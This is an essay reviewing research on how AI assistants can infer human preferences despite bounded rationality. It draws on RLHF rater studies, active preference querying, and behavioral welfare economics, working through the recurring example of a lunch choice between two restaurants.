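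However, a fitted rule doesn't show whether the participant holds a value or is taking a shortcut. The participant may believe that one dependent matters as much as three, or may have stopped counting to save effort. The rule is the same either way, but an assistant should copy it in the first case and count the dependents in the second. Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms describe the process people would ideally follow, and that real choices sometimes violate them. They also say that user studies should test whether people understand and trust the fitted models. Such a study could also ask participants which of their own rules they stand by, and the answers would provide some evidence about values that isn't in the choices.

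### Asking about what the person overlooked

Besides using response times and gaze to learn more from an answer, an observer can ask a better question. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. The person steers carefully around a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. A robot that assumed the demonstrations fully reflected the person's values could badly misjudge how much that distance matters.

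Merker and colleagues' robot first sorts the features of the task. It keeps what it learned about features that the person handled consistently in the demonstrations, discards what it learned about relevant features that the person seems to have neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, hardly matter. It then shows the person the two movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most and asks which is better. These movements usually differ in the neglected features. The robot can also name the feature it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on it.

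The person's answers still follow a noisy-rational formula, but each feature has its own β:

log odds of movement 1 = Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × (difference in feature i)

The weight wᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it in this comparison. When the robot asks the person to focus on one feature, it sets βᵢ to zero for every other feature. The method therefore assumes that the robot can detect what the person neglected and that people focus on the feature it names.

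In simulations, discarding the unreliable estimates improved performance after five questions by an average of 13% over a standard method of choosing questions. In a study with human participants, 12 people answered ten questions on each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Discarding the estimates and naming the neglected feature each helped the robot recover the right rewards, and the two worked better together. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers had told the participants what to aim for and told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study did not test whether the robot could detect neglect.

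Concentrating on one feature can hide trade-offs. If someone compares lunches only by the length of the walk, their answers show that they prefer a shorter walk, but not how much worse the food would have to be before they would walk further. In simulations with one neglected feature, asking people to concentrate on it helped for the first few questions, but then performance declined. One study participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't yet tested this.

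### Suggestions that are hard to check

People can't always judge what an assistant shows them. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a computer program, which the person accepts or rejects. A person may reject a change because it is bad or because it is too much trouble to check. In their model

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · (gain − ρ · g(d))))

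The gain is how much better the person would consider the work after the change. The size of the change is d, and g(d) increases with d. The parameter ρ measures how much trouble the person has checking large changes, and κ measures how decisively they respond.

The table uses an example from the paper, in which the gain equals d, g(d) is d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The third column shows the gains an assistant would infer if it ignored the effort of checking.

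| Size of change and true gain | Chance of acceptance | Gain inferred if checking takes no effort | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | −1.5 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | −4 | 4.5 |

The better the change, the worse such an assistant would think it was. The last column shows the Fisher information that one response gives about ρ when everything else is known. Here it equals

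κ² × g(d)² × P(accept) × P(reject)

Responses to small changes provide little information about ρ because checking them takes hardly any effort, and responses to huge changes provide little because the person nearly always rejects them. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the person will probably reject the most informative change. An assistant that only tries to get its suggestions accepted would rarely propose that change.

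In a simulated task where large changes were hard to check, an assistant that planned two suggestions ahead, taking into account what it would learn from each response, reached the person's goal 51.5% of the time. The best alternative without access to the right answers planned only one suggestion ahead and reached the goal 21.5% of the time. When checking was easier, planning further ahead gave no advantage.

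The tests simulated every person with the same formula that the assistant used. The formula assumes that large changes are harder to check and that people reject what they can't check. Neither assumption fits a single dangerous line in a program, which is a small change that people may accept because they don't notice the problem. A rejected suggestion also used up only one of a limited number of turns in the tests, but a real person would have to spend time reading it.

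### Teaching people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to bring people's answers closer to the preference model instead of improving the model. They mostly compared two ways a rater might judge a short clip of behavior. Most RLHF methods assume that raters add up the rewards collected during the clip. Raters may instead judge by regret, which is how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones available. A clip of someone winning the lottery has a high total reward but also high regret, because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

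In the researchers' delivery game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts ten moves away. In one clip it makes three moves towards the destination, and in another it makes three moves away and picks up two coins. The detour has the higher total reward, −1 compared with −3. But the direct clip has lower regret, because the vehicle can still finish with 40 points after it and only 36 after the detour. If people prefer the direct clip for that reason, a learner that assumes they judge by total reward might conclude that they dislike coins.

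The table shows whether people's answers moved significantly towards the intended way of judging, compared with a control group.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
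| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

A developer can't display the scores in practice, because calculating them requires the rewards that the developer is trying to learn. Teaching is more practical, but people who learned to calculate regret in one game didn't use it more in another. They reported more difficulty focusing than people who learned to calculate total reward, so they may have been tired. The control group's answers were also fairly close to regret already, which left less room for improvement.

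Rewording the question takes the least effort, but its effects are hard to control. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards total reward. In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to move people towards a third way of judging moved them significantly towards regret instead. Closer agreement with the model usually led to better inferred rewards. However, people who learned to calculate total reward agreed with that model more closely, yet the rewards inferred from their answers in the same game led to comparatively poor behavior.

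Teaching people how to answer may change the preferences their answers are supposed to reveal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. Their experiments can't show whether this would work for people's own values, because the researchers taught participants which rewards to use. Someone who practices judging lunches by their immediate outcomes, for example, may begin to care less about how they feel in the afternoon. Merker and colleagues' robot could also change people's preferences when it tells them what to concentrate on.

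Asking untrained people which option they prefer doesn't avoid the problem, since they still have to decide what the question means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments when they believed their answers would train an AI. One partial check would be to ask people a question the training doesn't cover, both before the training and some time after it. If their answers changed, the training had affected more than their responses to the question it does cover.

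The table compares what each method assumes in place of full rationality.

| Method | What it assumes | What data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the behavior model (Shah and colleagues) | People plan alike on similar tasks, and the observer knows some rewards or people are close to optimal | Behavior on many tasks, some with known rewards in one version | People have different biases on the new task, or the network plans badly |
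| Learn rewards directly (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Values and behavior go together in the same way in training and in use | Behavior and reward labels for many tasks | The population changes, the labels leave gaps, or nobody can label the values |
| Fit the decision process (Cousins and colleagues) | Choices follow the axioms | Many comparisons from each person | A shortcut looks like a value, or choices depend on the order of the options |
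| Ask about neglected features (Merker and colleagues) | The robot can detect neglect, and people attend to what it names | Demonstrations and a few comparisons | The robot misjudges what people neglected, or narrow questions hide trade-offs |
| Allow for the effort of checking (Zhu and colleagues) | Larger changes are harder to check, and people reject what they can't check | Accepted and rejected suggestions | People accept small changes with flaws they don't notice |
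| Teach people to fit the model (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Teaching changes people's answers but not what they want | Trained raters or reworded questions | People get tired, answers shift in an unintended direction, or the training changes their values |

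## Which departures from rationality count as mistakes

Even if one of these methods revealed exactly how a person's tastes, beliefs, habits and mental effort combine to produce their choices, an assistant would still have to decide which of these to serve and which to work around. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't settle that. A correct model of the person's behavior can't either, because it describes how each part affects their choices but not whether they would want it to.

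Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a growing practice of modeling people's welfare separately from the factors that lead them to choose unwisely. Those factors include false beliefs, as well as preferences that researchers judge irrelevant to welfare.

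### Effort as an obstacle or a preference

Suppose a person eats at A every day without looking at B's menu. As with Mara, B's food is better for them by 1 on half of all days, so checking the menu would improve the average lunch by 0.5. When a menu lasts three days, one check is worth 1.5, and the person checks. An observer who varies the stakes in this way finds that the person acts as if thinking about the menu made them worse off by 1.2.

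An assistant can read the menu and send a message on the days when B is better. If effort is only an obstacle to a good lunch, each message is worth 1 and the assistant should send it. But the person may value lunch as the one part of the day when they don't have to decide anything. A message then brings back the decision they were avoiding. They gain 1 from the food but lose 1.2 from the interruption, so they would be better off with A and no message.

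Both readings are consistent with the same choices and fitted cost. The experiments that distinguished Mara from Theo can't show which reading is right, because they measure the size of the cost, which is the same under both.

Economists call this normative ambiguity. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, point out that a cost added to a model to explain behavior may be a real loss to the person or only a convenient modeling device. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, worked out what follows for pensions, where many employees keep whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default. For any other rate,

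value the employee acts on = u − γ

value the employee gets = u − π · γ

Here u is how good the rate is for the employee, γ is the apparent burden of switching to it, and π is the share of that burden that really makes them worse off. Employees' choices reveal γ but not π. If employees correctly foresee the effort of choosing a rate, π is 1. If they overestimate it, π is between 0 and 1, and if they never think of switching, π is 0.

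The best policy can change with π. At the firm Goldin and Reck studied, the employer should push people to choose a rate for themselves if the real cost is below 8% of the apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee, and set the default that the fewest people would leave if it is higher. By the same reasoning, a message is worth sending in the lunch example if 1.2π is less than 1, that is, if π is below 83%.

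The ambiguity doesn't always matter. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov found in 2015 that the best default rate hardly changed from one behavioral model to another. Goldin and Reck explain that this tends to happen when the employer is only choosing among defaults. The models differ much more on whether to make people think at all, which the assistant also has to decide.

The assistant could send messages for a week and see whether the person turns them off. Turning them off would be some evidence that the person values being left alone. Leaving them on would be weaker evidence of the opposite, because changing a setting takes effort, and people often keep defaults they don't like.

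### Choices made under good conditions

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without asking what the person really wants. They argue that choices can guide an evaluator simply because the person made them. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict, the evaluator accepts that it is ambiguous which option is better.

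The main way they allow to reduce the ambiguity is to drop choices that people made while misperceiving their options. Evidence of misperception could come from a brain scan, a simple test of what the person knew, or the person saying that they had misunderstood. A choice made in one of these suspect situations counts as a mistake if it conflicts with choices made in better ones. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. The visitors know that cars come from the right, and nobody concludes from their behavior that they want to be hit.

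Suppose the person goes to B on its better days whenever B's menu is posted at the office door. When they would have to look for the menu, they go to A without knowing what B is serving. Bernheim and Rangel could treat the uninformed choice as suspect, which seems to favor the obstacle reading.

Bernheim and Rangel also distinguish conditions of choice from conditions of experience by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its color belongs to the experience. Reading the menu belongs to the choice, because the assistant can do it instead. Being interrupted by a message belongs to the experience. The relevant comparison is therefore between A in peace and B after a message, and the observer has never seen the person choose between those. The distinction is progress because the assistant could offer that choice, though Bernheim and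 Rangel acknowledge that different analysts may draw the line in different places.

Bernheim and Rangel's approach is less helpful when people know their options and still choose inconsistently. Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and stopped at the donut store, knew what both places served. Her earlier choice could be the better guide because she made it away from temptation, or her later one could be, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel think choices can't settle this. Asking Alice beforehand which choice to respect doesn't help, because her answer would be another choice made at a distance, and the dispute is over whether to trust those. Counting choices doesn't help either, since the conditions in which someone decides best may be rare. They recommend accepting the ambiguity, but an assistant ordering Alice's lunch has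 to pick one option.

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) raise the more basic objection that even a perfectly rational person's choices don't show whether they are better off for having had the choice. Someone who always shares when given the chance may enjoy sharing, or may share only to avoid feeling guilty and wish the chance had never come up. Similarly, a person who always follows the assistant's suggestions may be glad of them or feel unable to ignore them.

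### Finding mistakes through beliefs

Kőszegi and Rabin propose looking for mistakes in what people believe. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they describe mistakes as actions that people wouldn't take if they could fully assess the consequences. Their method infers a person's beliefs from situations in which nobody doubts what the person wants, such as a bet for money.

In their example, a woman has just seen a coin land heads three times. She can have $120 for heads and $90 for tails on the next flip, but she prefers $85 for heads and $120 for tails. With a fair coin, her choice is worth $2.50 less on average. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she must think that tails has at least a 54% chance. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and with no earlier flips she takes the bets with the higher average payoff. She evidently believes that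 a run of one side makes the other side more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

The observer can now interpret choices that would otherwise make no sense. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Someone who thought the coin was fair would be giving up fruit for nothing. Since she expects tails, she must like oranges better than apples, even though nobody has asked her to choose between them.

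This works well for the person who avoids B because they wrongly expect a long wait. Small bets on the length of the queue would reveal the belief, and the assistant could correct it. Bets could also show whether the person who never checks the menu overestimates the trouble. If they think checking takes ten minutes when it takes two, part of the 1.2 is a mistake. But if they know it takes two minutes and would still rather not check, there is no false belief to correct, and the method can't determine whether their reluctance deserves respect.

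Kőszegi and Rabin admit that one could always explain the woman's coin bets without a mistake by supposing that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. No choice she makes could refute this. They prefer the gambler's fallacy because it predicts how she will bet elsewhere, whereas explaining her bets as rational means assuming a new taste for each new case. That is a good reason to think she commits the fallacy, but it comes from psychology and common sense as well as from her choices.

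Bernheim and Rangel replied that reinterpreting choices in this way may sometimes be possible, but in most cases is probably beyond current economics, neuroscience and psychology. Bernheim later objected more generally that attempts to find a person's well-being behind their choices face serious conceptual difficulties.

Mistakes are harder to identify in people's forecasts of their own feelings than in their beliefs about coin flips. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Giordano and colleagues in which heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who were satiated when asked offered less than those who were deprived, although the dose was for the same future occasion. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that people without a craving underestimate how strong it will be.

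Read and van Leeuwen ran a similar experiment with snacks. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later, and they picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. The workers who had just eaten may have underestimated next week's hunger, or the hungry ones may have overestimated it. Asking them again when the snack arrived wouldn't settle which, because their answer would also depend on how hungry they were then.

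### Whether there is a rational self to recover

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss the snack experiment and doubt that either choice is the correct one. They criticize preference purification, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and then reconstructs what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have found mental processes that produce both consistent and inconsistent choices, but nobody has explained how an inner agent with complete and consistent preferences would work.

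In one experiment, the median value people put on a coffee mug was $7.12 if they owned it and were asked to sell, and $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as much, so the difference seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and a copy of Joe called SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake is. He may still be unable to determine which he should choose, because there may be no correct rate at which to trade health against enjoyment.

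B's menu makes the thought experiment even more awkward for purification. A copy of the person with unlimited attention would read every menu without effort and always pick the better food, so purification would automatically adopt the obstacle reading. But the copy would have no need for a rest from decisions, which the real person may value.

Infante and colleagues concede that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When suppliers sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs and a customer picks a more expensive one, it is reasonable to assume that the customer wanted to pay less. Price ranks the tariffs objectively, so an observer can identify the mistake without assuming an inner rational agent. The American pedestrians are a similar case, but mugs and snacks have no such objective ranking.

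The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 book had endorsed a form of purification, published a comment on their article. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they had criticized. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on how the person reasons. This answers the psychological objection but doesn't tell us what the mug is worth, because consistently valuing it at $3 is as coherent as consistently valuing it at $7.

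Sugden's alternative, set out in *The Community of Advantage*, is to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that this alternative has limitations of its own. One difficulty is that posting every lunch menu at the office door gives people more opportunities but doesn't obviously benefit someone who would rather not think about the options.

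### Preferences built while choosing

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further in doubting that preferences are ready-made, arguing that people construct them from reasons and values, often while choosing. It proposes to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as health or friendship, then weighs these standards against each other, and finally chooses. Sometimes the weighing fails. For example, someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship may find neither option better, but not find them equally good either.

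People can usually do the weighing for lunch, and the paper accepts that a single reward function may be good enough in such narrow settings. Its suggestion to look for reasons is more useful here. If the person says, "Lunch is when I rest my head," that reason suggests something the fitted penalty of 1.2 doesn't show, which is that they would dislike messages during a hard week and might welcome them on vacation. The assistant could therefore also check whether the stated reason predicts what they do.

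The paper proposes that an assistant should aim to meet standards that suit its role, rather than to satisfy the user's preferences. The people affected should negotiate these standards. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants, and in a hard choice it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets their values change but doesn't manipulate them.

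These standards are most helpful where people already agree about them, as they mostly do about manipulation and harm to others. They don't determine whether an assistant should interrupt somebody's lunch. To respect the person's values, the assistant has to know whether the person values resting their head or is using it as an excuse.

Later work has extended the paper more often than it has rebutted it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) builds on it by reviewing 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) agrees that people construct preferences through interaction, and adds that people have several layers of preferences and it is unclear which should have authority. It also warns that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects them or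 changes what they want. If a year of messages turned our person into a keen reader of menus, their satisfaction afterwards wouldn't show that the assistant had been right to start sending them.

### When a sensible habit fails

Under resource-rational models, many apparent errors look like sensible ways to save effort. A person who never checks the menu loses 0.5 per lunch but avoids effort equivalent to 1.2, so they are choosing well if checking really is that much effort for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* presents this as an attractive standard for interpreting people because it is forgiving and gives more weight to choices they made after longer thought.

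That extra weight is reasonable for a choice of career, but for lunch it would again favor the obstacle reading, because the person is trying to avoid thinking for longer. Calling the habit efficient also doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because the calculation already assumes that the whole 1.2 is a real loss, and that assumption is in question.

A habit can be efficient on average and still fail the person in a particular case. Looking left before crossing takes almost no thought and works for years in America. It may even be the best habit for someone who will spend only one week of their life in London, but we should still stop them if they are about to step in front of a bus. Likewise, our person's policy of not checking is sensible, but it will make them miss out if B is serving a dish today that they would enjoy 5 more than anything at A.

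The assistant doesn't have to follow the person's policy, because it can look at each menu with little effort. It should send the message about the special dish on either reading, since the message is worth 5 if effort is only an obstacle and 3.8 if the interruption is a real loss of 1.2. The choice of reading matters only for messages that would improve lunch by less than 1.2. An assistant that can't tell which reading is right could therefore start by sending the messages with large gains and ask the person about those with small ones.

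Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, use the same trade-off for a different purpose. Instead of looking for one person's hidden reward, they want AI systems to approximate the agreements that people with different values would reach in fair negotiations. Negotiating everything would take too long, so the system picks the method m with the highest expected value of

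(product of everyone's gains) − cost of the method

Suppose two colleagues can eat together at A or B. Compared with eating alone, one gains 3 and the other gains 1 at A, for a product of 3, while each gains 2 at B, for a product of 4. Simulating their negotiation shows that they would agree on B, and is worth 4 minus the effort it takes, measured on the same scale. Taking turns between A and B averages 3.5 and takes almost no effort, so it is better if the simulation takes more than 0.5 of effort. If all the gains were ten times as large, the products would be 300 and 400, and the simulation would easily be worth the effort.

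Levine and colleagues tested language models on 120 easy cases, where following the usual rule was best for everyone, and 120 hard ones, where breaking the rule was best. Models told to follow rules wrote short answers and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models allowed to choose a method fell in between. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using agreement as the standard, so the test shows that models can apply the method but not whether agreement is the right standard.

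Treating rules as shortcuts to agreement also helps explain when to make exceptions. A town may ban noise after 10 p.m. because most neighbors would want that. If every neighbor is invited to a New Year's Eve party and agrees to the noise, enforcing the ban would benefit nobody.

People can settle conflicts by agreement without deciding whose values are correct, but the formula still requires a number for each person's gain. Levine et al. mostly take these gains to be preferences or welfare. If one of the two colleagues would rather not think about lunch, the simulation has to specify whether that person's negotiator bargains for better food or for a quiet hour.
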